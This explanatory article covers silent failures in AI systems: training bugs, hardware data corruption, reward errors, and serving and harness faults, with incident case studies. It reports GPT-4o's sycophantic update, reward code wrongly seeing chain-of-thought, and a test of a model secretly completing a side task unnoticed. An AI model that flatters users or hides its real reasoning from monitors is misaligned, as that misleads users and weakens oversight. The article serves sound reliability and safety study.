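# Hidden bugs, incomplete specifications and unplanned abilities: how AI systems fail unexpectedly and how such failures are found before release

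## Why AI systems do things nobody wrote

An AI system such as a chatbot or a coding assistant combines code that programmers write with a model that is learned through training. The model is a very large collection of numbers (its parameters), which a training program adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs score well on some measure. No one picks those numbers individually, and no one can simply read them to find out what the system will do with a new request. A programmer can make a mistake in the code, or training can produce behaviour that the developers neither wanted nor foresaw, and a user may see the same bad answer in both cases.

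The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can do many kinds of task, from producing text and images to operating a computer. According to the report, building a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. A developer who discovers a flaw late therefore has a strong reason to patch the finished model rather than train another.

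### How a language model becomes a product

Work on a language model starts with text, which a program called a tokenizer cuts into tokens, that is, words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model goes through this text and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training raises the probability of the token that did come next. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the quantity to be maximised:

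$$\mathcal{J}_{NTP}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

Here x₀ to x_T are the tokens of a text and θ is the model's parameters. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds −0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds −4.6, so the tokens with the lowest probabilities influence training most. People write the program that computes this sum, the layout of the network and the rules for selecting the text, but training sets θ. Nothing in the formula measures truth, manners or the needs of a user. Any knowledge or skill the model has at this point is there because it helped to predict text.

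In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses so that it learns to produce similar ones. People choose these examples but do not always write them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's examples as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". *ZetaGPT* (2026) publishes the pipeline for a small reference model that was fine-tuned on pairs generated by GPT-4. A new model may therefore learn partly from the output of an older one, including its habits.

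In reinforcement learning the examples give way to a score. The model receives a question q and writes an output o, a reward function r returns a number for that output, and training shifts the parameters so that outputs with high rewards become more likely:

$$\mathcal{J}_{RL}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(o)\,]$$

The symbol π_θ denotes the model that produces the outputs, and E denotes an average over questions and outputs. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) distinguishes two sources of reward. For a mathematics problem, a hand-written rule can compare the output with a reference answer. For matters of taste, developers ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a second model, the reward model, to predict such preferences. Rule-based rewards were still largely confined to formal subjects when *Language Models that Think,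 Chat Better* (2025) appeared, so one learned system grades another on helpfulness, tact and good judgement. Both kinds of reward are proxy rewards, measurable scores that stand in for what the designers want. OpenAI combines several of them, covering whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and adds that each "has its quirks". People write the rules, collect the preferences and set the weights between the signals, but the training process finds the behaviour that earns the reward.

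After training, a model runs on a serving stack, the software and hardware that use it to turn requests into answers. The stack converts a request into tokens, runs the model's calculation on specialised chips, picks one token from the resulting probabilities, appends it and repeats, for many users at once. People write all of this code rather than training it. A fault in the serving stack can make answers worse even when the model is unchanged, as happened in the incidents described in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem.

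The model runs inside a harness, a program that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. People write the harness, including the system prompt, a block of standing instructions in plain language, but how the model responds to those instructions depends on its training. Changing the harness is the quickest way to intervene. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, turned out to flatter users. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night and began replacing the model on Monday. The replacement took about a day.

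### A sorting function and a helpful assistant

Two conditions fully describe what a function that sorts a list of numbers should return: the output has the same numbers as the input, and no number is greater than the one after it. A program can check both conditions for any list. If the function returns 2, 3, 1 instead of 1, 2, 3, a programmer can step through the code, find the single line that makes a loop stop one place too early, and fix the fault by correcting that line.

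The makers of an AI assistant want it to be helpful, but no program can check helpfulness for every request, and people disagree about what counts as helpful. The makers convey what they want through the system's specification, which here means everything they use to define what the system should do: requirements, training data, reward, instructions and tests. These can conflict. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, already contained the instruction "don't be sycophantic" when the company released the flattering update. By OpenAI's account, the rewards encouraged the behaviour that this instruction forbade. There was no faulty line of code to correct, so the company went back to an earlier model.

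In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues observed that engineers turn to machine learning exactly when they cannot express the desired behaviour in program logic without relying on outside data. This gap should therefore not be blamed on carelessness. If someone could fully specify a helpful answer, there would be much less need for a learned assistant.

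Strictly, a bug is an error in the part of a system that people wrote, such as a line of code, a setting or a step that prepares data. Willison (2025) called the April episode an "AI personality bug", a natural but broader use of the word that covers learned behaviour with no single mistake behind it. A silent failure is an error that gives wrong or worse results without a crash, a warning or an obvious change in the usual metrics. Learned systems are prone to silent failures because a model returns some answer to almost any input, and a slightly worse answer looks much like a good one. A model is opaque in the sense that its owner can print every parameter and still not know why it gave a particular reply. Behaviour is emergent when it appears in the trained or assembled system although nobody specified it.

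The causes of failure are worth keeping apart too, because they call for different repairs:

- Wrong code: someone made an error in the training program or the serving stack, and correcting it removes the cause, though a model already trained with the error may need retraining.
- Incomplete specification: the code runs as intended, but the score or the instructions leave out something the designers cared about. The habit of some GPT models of slipping creature words into unrelated answers belongs here.
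- Undetermined generalisation: many different models fit the training data and pass the same tests, yet behave differently on new inputs, and training picks one of them more or less arbitrarily.
- Unplanned ability: a larger or further trained model can do something that was never a training target. It may be a welcome surprise or a dangerous one.
- Interaction: each part meets its own requirements and the combination fails.

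Real incidents often mix these. The last cause also has the longest history outside computing.

### Perrow's normal accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, which damaged its core. A relief valve had failed, and pressure then rose in one vessel, the pressurizer, while it fell in the reactor core. The operators feared overfilling the pressurizer and throttled back the emergency water, which deprived the core of cooling. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom the inquiry asked for a position paper, rejected the explanation that the operators had blundered. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he noted that they did what at least some experts had advised months before. Operators at a plant near Toledo had done the same in 1977, with the reactor at about nine percent of capacity, and escaped without core damage. An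 engineer at the manufacturer wrote a warning memo afterwards, but it was still circulating in the company when Three Mile Island failed nineteen months later. Perrow refused to call this a breakdown of communication, because the memo was one of many and its low priority was wrong only in hindsight.

Perrow generalised the case in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, using two properties of systems. The essay *When Accidents Are Normal* reproduces his definitions. A system is interactively complex when its components can affect one another outside the normal production sequence, whether by design or not. It is tightly coupled when there is "no slack or buffer or give" between its parts. Complexity makes some combinations of small failures impossible to foresee and hard to understand as they happen. Tight coupling lets those failures spread before anyone has worked out what is happening. Perrow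 argued that accidents are "normal" in systems with both properties, by which he meant inevitable, not frequent. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds more interactions. He proposed building systems in modules, so that a failure in one stays there, and abandoning dangerous systems that cannot be divided this way.

Normal accident theory applies less widely than its popularity suggests. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) wrote that a normal accident required that "everyone tries very hard to play safe", and he excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima as failures of management. A year earlier, Perrow (2011) had presented Fukushima as the kind of disaster that normal accidents produce. Between the two publications, the plant's owner admitted it had ignored warnings. Because the classification can change with what an inquiry finds, it is of limited use for prediction.

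Researchers at Berkeley raised a different objection, that some organisations do hazardous, complex work under time pressure and hardly ever fail. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations aboard US aircraft carriers. The USS *Enterprise* had reached 250,000 arrested landings, which required about a million settings of the gear that stops the aircraft, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of a plane. The researchers attributed this record to constant retraining, cross-checks by many listeners on the same radio channels, and a rule that even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck must suspend operations on seeing a danger. They also saw the risks to crew and equipment rise on a ship that had lost two weeks of preparation to budget cuts.

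Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticised both Perrow and the Berkeley group in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). Perrow's chart ranks nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, although their safety records are good, and gives low rankings to mining and much of manufacturing, which have bad records. He should have assessed individual designs instead of whole industries. The Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records, so it could not show that the practices it observed there caused those records. Those organisations also had nearly complete technical knowledge of their work and used technology that changed slowly.

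Leveson and colleagues distinguish reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specified requirements, and safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, so a system can be reliable without being safe. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the onboard software shut down the engines when it received them. The spacecraft crashed even though its legs, software and engines had all met their requirements.

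*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) argues that in high-risk uses the people and the AI system must together function as a high-reliability organisation. That aim is hard to dispute, but the conditions that Leveson and colleagues identified are missing. Developers lack near-complete knowledge of what a trained model will do, and the technology changes often (OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year). One practice from aircraft carriers may transfer better than the rest. A sailor can be trusted to stop a landing because stopping leads to a safe state, and a developer who holds back an update usually has a similar safe state in the old model. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that a new model was slightly off. The company launched it anyway because its metrics were good, and later called that the wrong decision.

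Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, arguing that AI developers already show the organisational patterns that preceded Three Mile Island, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Their warning deserves attention, particularly the point that a company can complete every safety procedure and still cause a disaster. But their evidence has the opposite weakness to the Berkeley group's. The three cases were chosen because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often the same patterns end well.

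### Changing anything changes everything

Perrow's remedy, dividing a system into modules, is also standard in software. Programmers give each part a narrow interface so that they can change it without disturbing the others. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in 2015 that machine learning undermines this separation. Their paper reports engineering experience without measurements, and it concerns prediction systems with hand-picked input signals, built years before today's language models, but its central argument has lasted.

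Training sets the weight a model gives each input based on all the others. If the values of one input start to follow a different pattern, retraining may change the weight of every other input. Adding or removing an input can do the same, as can changing the training settings or the selection of data. The paper called this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". An improvement can therefore do harm. Suppose one team's signal has always read too high and another team's model has learned to compensate. When the first team corrects the signal, the second team's predictions go wrong, even though nobody has introduced a bug. A compiler can list which pieces of code depend on one another, but the paper noted that comparable tools for data dependencies were rare.

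"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" roughly estimates that machine learning might make up at most 5 percent of the code in a mature system, with the rest moving data in and out. To guard against failures, the paper suggests freezing a copy of an input signal until someone has vetted the new version, though the frozen data may become stale. It also suggests regularly testing what happens when each input is left out and monitoring the model's predictions for shifts as they occur.

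Many changes to an AI system have effects too small to matter, but testing each change separately does not show which ones will matter together. OpenAI ran into this problem with the update that made its model flatter users. Its engineers had tested several changes one by one, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each had looked beneficial. According to the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

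## Training errors that raise no alarm

A bug in a sorting function produces an unsorted list, but a training program with a bug often still produces a model that works, because training repeatedly corrects the model's errors. At every step, the program compares the model's predictions with the data and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error fastest. If one part of the model computes something slightly wrong, later gradients push the other parameters towards values that compensate. If the gradients themselves are slightly wrong, most steps still move the parameters in a useful direction, and the model learns more slowly or ends up a little worse than it should.

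Developers mainly watch the loss, which for a language model is the average of the log-probabilities from the previous section with the sign reversed, so lower is better. The loss also falls in many faulty runs. Nobody knows beforehand exactly how low a new model's loss should be at a given step, so a curve that is two percent too high looks normal. Developers can also miss an obvious warning. The loss of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, had not improved for seven days when a developer noticed.

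That example comes from *Training with Confidence*, by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, who also collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, most of them from public bug reports. Mistakes in the user's code and in the training framework each caused 32 percent of the errors. Mathematical routines and hardware accounted for 12 percent each, and compilers for 8 percent. Some of the errors were simple. One programmer forgot to clear the old gradient before computing a new one. Another enlarged images to 1,024 pixels a side instead of 224, which made every step much slower while loss and accuracy changed normally.

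The collection gives a good idea of where silent errors arise, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are. The researchers searched for reports with words such as "silent" and "correctness", then kept only the cases that someone had fully diagnosed, so the collection leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

### The BLOOM copies that drifted apart

One of the 88 errors affected the training of BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion parameters. Hugging Face trained it over three and a half months in 2022 on 384 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. A model of that size does not fit on one GPU, so the engineers split its large layers among several. They did not split the LayerNorm layers, which rescale the numbers that pass through the network. These layers make up less than 1 percent of the model, so splitting them would save too little memory to justify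 the extra communication between GPUs. Each GPU in a group therefore held a full copy of these layers, and the copies had to stay identical.

They stay identical only if every GPU applies the same update. Before an update, the program clips the gradient as a protection against oversized steps. If the gradient g is longer than a limit c, the program shrinks it to that length:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

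BF16Optimizer, the part of the DeepSpeed training library that applied weight updates, had a logic error. For layers that were not split across GPUs, it clipped the gradient on the first GPU only. If the limit is 1 and the gradient has length 5, the first GPU uses a gradient one fifth as long as the other GPUs use for the same layer, so their copies of the layer differ after that step.

The program did not crash, and loss and accuracy looked normal. The training program did not compare the copies, which were supposed to be equal. The mismatch becomes visible only when someone merges the pieces from all the GPUs into a single file, at the end of training or when the number of GPUs changes, for instance after a breakdown. BLOOM's developers found it after 10 days while investigating a different error. Jiang and colleagues report in one passage that the repair took nine more days, and in another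 that diagnosis and repair took 12 days.

Jiang and colleagues trained a small model with the same bug and compared its loss before and after they merged the copies. Merging after 2,000 training steps made the loss on test data 2.7 percent worse, and merging after 4,000 steps made it 4.7 percent worse. Before the merge, the bug did not show up in the loss because each part of the model was using its own version of the layer.

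### Learning the rules from correct runs

The DeepSpeed bug broke the obvious rule that the copies must be equal after every step. Programmers call such a rule an invariant. It must hold throughout a correct run, and software can check it automatically. Training libraries change too fast for anyone to write and maintain all their invariants by hand, so Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, which infers them from programs believed to be correct.

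TrainCheck first runs sample programs, such as the official examples for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. It records which library functions they call, in what order, and how the model's parameters change. It then uses these records to fill in a small set of rule templates. One template requires two values to always be equal. A second requires one event to happen during another; for example, a call to the optimizer's update function must change some parameters. A third fixes the order in which certain functions run.

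Most of the resulting hypotheses are false as stated. When TrainCheck applied the first template to model parameters, it produced the claim that any two arrays of parameters are equal, which failed 38 times for every time it held. An ordinary statistical filter would discard this claim, but TrainCheck looks for a condition that separates the successes from the failures. It found that the claim holds when the two arrays have the same name, sit on different GPUs and belong to a layer that is not split. With this condition, the claim is the rule that the DeepSpeed bug violated. If no condition separates the cases, TrainCheck drops the hypothesis.

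The researchers had expected to need probabilistic rules, because training involves so much randomness. They found that the randomness mostly appears in high-level measures such as the loss, and that strict rules work one level below. The rules also transfer from small runs to large ones. A run on two GPUs was enough to infer the rule that BLOOM needed.

Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real errors that they had reproduced. It caught 18, each within one step of the fault first taking effect. It missed a bug that made a program miscount its steps and stop early, and another that affected only the saving of the model. Detectors that watched loss, accuracy and gradient size for spikes, stalls and anomalies caught two between them, both cases in which the model had stopped learning. An array-shape checker caught one. TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown library bugs.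 On realistic workloads, its checks typically slowed training by less than 2 percent.

These results probably overstate TrainCheck's performance a little, because the researchers based its templates on a collection of 88 silent errors they had studied, and six of the 20 test cases came from that collection. The false alarm rate stayed below 2 percent when TrainCheck had five or six similar programs to learn from, but it checks so many rules that a person may still have many reports to read. In one diagnosis, it reported 100 violations, of which 52 were real. Coverage also depends on the sample programs. Only one of 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials trained a "mixture of experts" model, in which each input passes through only some parts of the network, so a random choice of tutorials usually yielded no rules for that feature. TrainCheck could also learn a mistake as a rule if all the sample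 programs shared it.

### Finding the first number that differs

Engineers often already distrust a run but have to find the fault among millions of operations. At ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok, an alarm went off after more than 3,000 steps of a run on about a thousand GPUs. Experts spent five days repeating the run with different settings and components without finding the cause. It was a race condition, an error whose effect depends on which of several simultaneous operations finishes first. The error had been in PyTorch for seven years, in a routine that computes gradients for the model's table of tokens. With certain rare combinations of tokens, it corrupted a few rows of the table on one GPU. In the next step, the loss was between 4 and 5 and differed from that of a correct run by about 0.00001.

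*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that researchers at the University of Michigan and ByteDance built together for such cases. Engineers already ran a suspect job next to a trusted one from the same saved state and compared the loss curves. This is a form of differential testing, in which any difference between two versions that should agree counts as a possible bug. OpGuard refines this practice by comparing the arrays inside the model instead of the curves, and it requires them to match bit for bit.

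Exact matching is difficult because computers round the result of each addition, so the same numbers added in a different order can give a slightly different total. Engineers usually accept small differences, but a tolerance wide enough for harmless rounding will also let a few corrupted rows through. OpGuard removes the harmless differences beforehand by fixing the random seeds, the order of the data, the algorithms libraries choose and the order in which GPUs add up their results. It does not fix the timing of custom code. Correct code gives the same answer whatever the timing, so a difference from that source is evidence of a bug.

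During both runs, OpGuard computes a short fingerprint of the arrays that enter and leave each main operation of the model. It then pairs one run's operations with the other's, allowing for local reordering, and goes through the pairs until two fingerprints differ. Everything before that pair is identical, so the search for the fault can start there.

ByteDance's engineers used OpGuard on 20 production failures that simpler methods had not resolved. Each time, the first difference was in the faulty operation or in the first operation to use its output. OpGuard also succeeded on eight of ten bugs from public projects. TTrace, an earlier tool that accepts small numerical differences, flagged 11 of the 20 production cases and left a much larger region to search.

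For 11 of those failures, Zhou and colleagues report that manual work took between four hours and 14 days, compared with 5 to 30 minutes with OpGuard. The gap is surely large, but the manual figure counts all the time since someone opened a ticket, while the OpGuard figure covers only the time spent inspecting its results. That figure is the engineers' own estimate and leaves out the runs that produced the results. In its usual debugging mode, OpGuard makes a run take 1.25 to 1.45 times as long.

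The method also depends on a good reference. If both runs contain the same bug and it has the same effect in each, comparing them will not reveal it. A failure can also disappear when the run is repeated at a smaller scale. One failure on 1,024 machines did not recur on 512 because the smaller run happened to exclude the machine with defective hardware.

### When the hardware miscalculates

A processor can return a wrong result without any error signal, a fault that engineers call silent data corruption. OpGuard has a separate mode that checks for this fault alongside production jobs, with almost no overhead. This mode has identified 21 faulty machines, all of which had passed their vendors' health checks. The problem occurs regularly in large training runs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six interruptions from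 this cause in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained Gemini.

Earlier research had mostly simulated such faults. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 real machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed its tests, and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data. A compiler fixed the order of every instruction so that healthy machines produced identical results, and any difference within a pair had to come from the hardware.

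The researchers then measured the damage on three scales, starting with individual calculations. After each block of the network, they replaced the faulty machine's results with the correct ones, which stopped errors from building up. Three of the 15 machines made no errors under these conditions. On the worst machine, about 2.9 percent of the values in one kind of calculation were wrong. Errors often came in bursts, with long correct stretches between them.

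For single training steps, they reset the parameters to the correct values after each update and compared the gradients. With g as the correct gradient at step j and g′ as the faulty machine's, they recorded the largest relative error:

$$\max_j \frac{\lVert g'_j - g_j \rVert}{\lVert g_j \rVert}$$

It never exceeded 5.1 percent on any machine.

Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate. During pretraining, the loss on every faulty machine stayed almost identical to the loss on the healthy one, while the parameters drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's. They drifted at a similar speed on most machines, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error mainly starts the divergence, which the ordinary dynamics of training then widen.

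When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on sets of multiple-choice questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On a set of mathematics questions, the faulty machines' models disagreed with the healthy machine's model on at most 42 percent of answers, while shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 57 percent. But on one reading comprehension task, a faulty machine produced a model with an accuracy of zero, compared with 91 percent for the healthy machine's model. The faulty model's loss had jumped near the end of training and had no time to recover. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier in the same task and ended with normal models.

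Ma and colleagues tried a standard safeguard that adds a checksum to each matrix multiplication. It raised frequent alarms on only one of the 15 machines, and it does not work at the low numerical precision common in training. They concluded that the most reliable check may be to have a spare set of processors repeat another set's calculations and compare the gradients. Their experiments may overstate the danger, because each model ran entirely on one faulty machine, which makes the effects easier to see than in a run with one bad machine among hundreds. They may also understate it, because the finer measurements slowed the processors down, and machines under less load made fewer errors.

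### Errors in the reward

All these checks test whether the training computation runs correctly. In reinforcement learning, training can fail even when the computation is correct, because the reward it maximises may be wrong.

In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI were training a version of GPT-2 to continue texts in ways that human raters liked. While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the raters liked least. A flipped reward would normally have led to gibberish, but according to their paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that keeps the model close to its original way of writing, so the text stayed fluent. The raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. Anyone who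 read a few samples would have seen the problem, but the researchers were asleep and discovered it only when training had finished. The paper suggests adopting something like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line stop production, so that any rater could halt a run.

Anthropic's more recent error was much harder to see in the output. Its Claude models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic tries to keep this text from affecting the reward, because otherwise training can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, and people who read it will learn less about what the model is doing. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the reward code access to the reasoning in about 8 percent of that model's reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at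 a task). The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which Anthropic gives no percentage.

Anthropic does not know whether the exposure significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In one experiment, replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not hurt its results, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. Another experiment tested whether the model could carry out a secret side task unnoticed. In cases with long reasoning, it succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time, compared with about zero for earlier models. Mythos Preview is also much more capable than those models, so this result does not show that the error caused the increase.

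A simple automatic test for such errors appears in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique from an AI safety organisation. Take a finished episode, change only the reasoning, and compute the reward again. If q is the task, c the reasoning and o everything else the model did, the reward should satisfy

$$r(q, c, o) = r(q, c', o)$$

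for any substitute reasoning c′. This is an invariant in the same sense as the equality of BLOOM's copies. Some rewards come from models whose scores vary from one run to the next, so a tester would first measure that variation and then look for larger changes. The test detects influence, which is narrower than exposure: reward code that receives the reasoning and ignores it will pass.

Redwood Research also suggests that someone read 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward code. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty and the sample is random, the chance that all 100 look clean is about 1 in 4,000. However, that person must know that reasoning does not belong in the input, and there may be no representative sample before a model's first full training run. A separate, earlier error in the training of Opus 4.6 would probably have escaped this check. By Redwood Research's account,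 it exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, so 100 random examples would have had at most a 1 percent chance of including one. Those samples were concentrated near the end of training, where they may still have influenced the model's behaviour, and Redwood Research proposes that audits look especially at that stage.

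## Faults in the software that runs a model

The faults in this section lie in the serving stack or the harness, not in the model's parameters, where training errors end up. Engineers keep changing this software long after training has ended, so an assistant can get worse from one week to the next even though its parameters are the same. Users who notice may wrongly suspect that the provider has swapped in a cheaper model.

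### From request to answer

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts of an inference engine, the central program of a serving stack. Besides the parts that handle tokens, the engine has a parser, which puts each request into a standard form, and a job manager, which runs the request alongside those of other users. A large provider runs many servers, so a load balancer first sends each request to one of them.

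A sampler picks each new token from the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token. At higher settings, providers often exclude improbable tokens. In top-p sampling, the sampler starts with the most probable token and adds the next most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, then draws one token at random from that group.

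A request can go to the wrong server, the software can compute the wrong probabilities, or the sampler can mishandle correct ones. Anthropic had all three problems at once in August 2025.

### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why, relying on figures that only the company could collect. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own optimised code, and the company aims for the same quality on all of them.

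On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at a time. These servers gave worse answers to short requests, for reasons Anthropic does not explain. The error at first affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to the load balancing sent many more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 percent. The routing was "sticky", so a user who landed on the wrong server tended to stay there for the rest of the conversation. About 30 percent of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted in this period.

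The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on the TPU servers. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Engineers undid the change on 2 September.

The third fault dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes lost the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround. The cause was that two operations on the same probabilities could run at different precision. Claude's probabilities are 16-bit numbers in bf16 format, which keeps only two or three decimal digits. The TPU's vector processor works natively with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven, so the compiler (XLA, which translates the program into TPU instructions) converts some operations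 to 32 bits to save time.

A simplified example shows how this can remove a token. Suppose "red" has a probability of 0.4009 and "blue" has 0.4001, with other tokens sharing the rest. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/512, so both values round to 205/512, or about 0.4004. Suppose also that the sampler keeps the top token in one step and adds the lower-ranked tokens in a second. If the first step runs in 16 bits, the two tokens tie, and it keeps whichever comes first in the vocabulary, say "blue". If the second step runs in 32 bits, it ranks "red" first and therefore skips it. Neither step keeps "red", so the most probable token can no longer appear. Anthropic's real sampler is more complicated and sorts probabilities across tens of chips, but its top token vanished for the same basic reason, which was that different operations identified different tokens as the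 most probable.

In August 2025, engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the December workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. Removing it exposed a different bug. The sampler used an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but can make mistakes among the least probable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. Sculley and colleagues described a similar problem, in which correcting one part of a system breaks another that had come to depend on the error.

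The bug was hard to diagnose because its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as well. Engineers then switched to an exact version of the operation after finding that it no longer slowed the system down much.

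### Why benchmarks and trial releases missed them

Anthropic's pre-release checks did not stop the three faults. Before a change reaches everyone, the company runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers check some outputs by hand, and releases the change to a small "canary" group.

The small share of misrouted requests partly explains the failure. If a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, misrouting 0.8 percent of requests would lower average accuracy by 0.16 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions that the model answers correctly 80 percent of the time, chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so detecting the drop would take hundreds of thousands of questions. Those questions would also have to pass through the same routing as users' requests, and Anthropic did not commit to continuous evaluation on its production systems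 until after the incident.

These bugs would also have been hard to catch with a canary release. The misrouting affected few requests at first and became much more common only after a load-balancing change more than three weeks later, which nobody had reason to suspect. The sampler bug appeared only at particular batch sizes, which a small group of users might not produce. The corrupted tokens were easier to see, but they appeared only occasionally, and Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When it does, a benchmark that grades only the final answer records no error.

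Users could notice the faults more easily because the sticky routing concentrated the damage on some of them. But their reports contradicted one another because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working code from broken code, and it now tests new deployments for unexpected characters.

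### A worse harness around the same model

In April 2026, Anthropic explained another wave of complaints, this time about Claude Code. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes in the harness. It reported that the serving stack was working normally and that developers who called the models directly saw no change. Willison (2026), summarizing the update, wrote that the models themselves were not to blame.

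The first was a deliberate change. Claude Code has a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts, and more reasoning usually gives better results but takes longer. Some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium. In its tests, medium had given slightly weaker results with much shorter delays on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, so on 7 April the company restored the old one. The problem was a misjudgment of what users wanted, not an error in the code.

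The second change did contain a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning with each new request, so that the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. To reduce the cost of these requests, Anthropic caches the input it has already processed, but it discards the cache after a period of inactivity. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Anthropic would have to process the input again anyway, so engineers decided that the program should drop the old reasoning once at that point. The version they released on 26 March dropped it on every later turn as well. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the program dropped even the reasoning from the current turn. The model carried on with less and less information about its own decisions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also prevented Anthropic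 from reusing the cached input, which it believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

Human and automated code reviews, tests of individual functions and of the whole program, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff had all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April. When it later gave the faulty code and the related code repositories to Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 for review, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

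The third change was a line added to the system prompt on 16 April because Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. It set limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April and now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version, because many had been using a version for testing new features.

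The two incidents looked much alike from outside. In both, overlapping changes reached different users at different times, and the complaints together gave a vague impression of decline.

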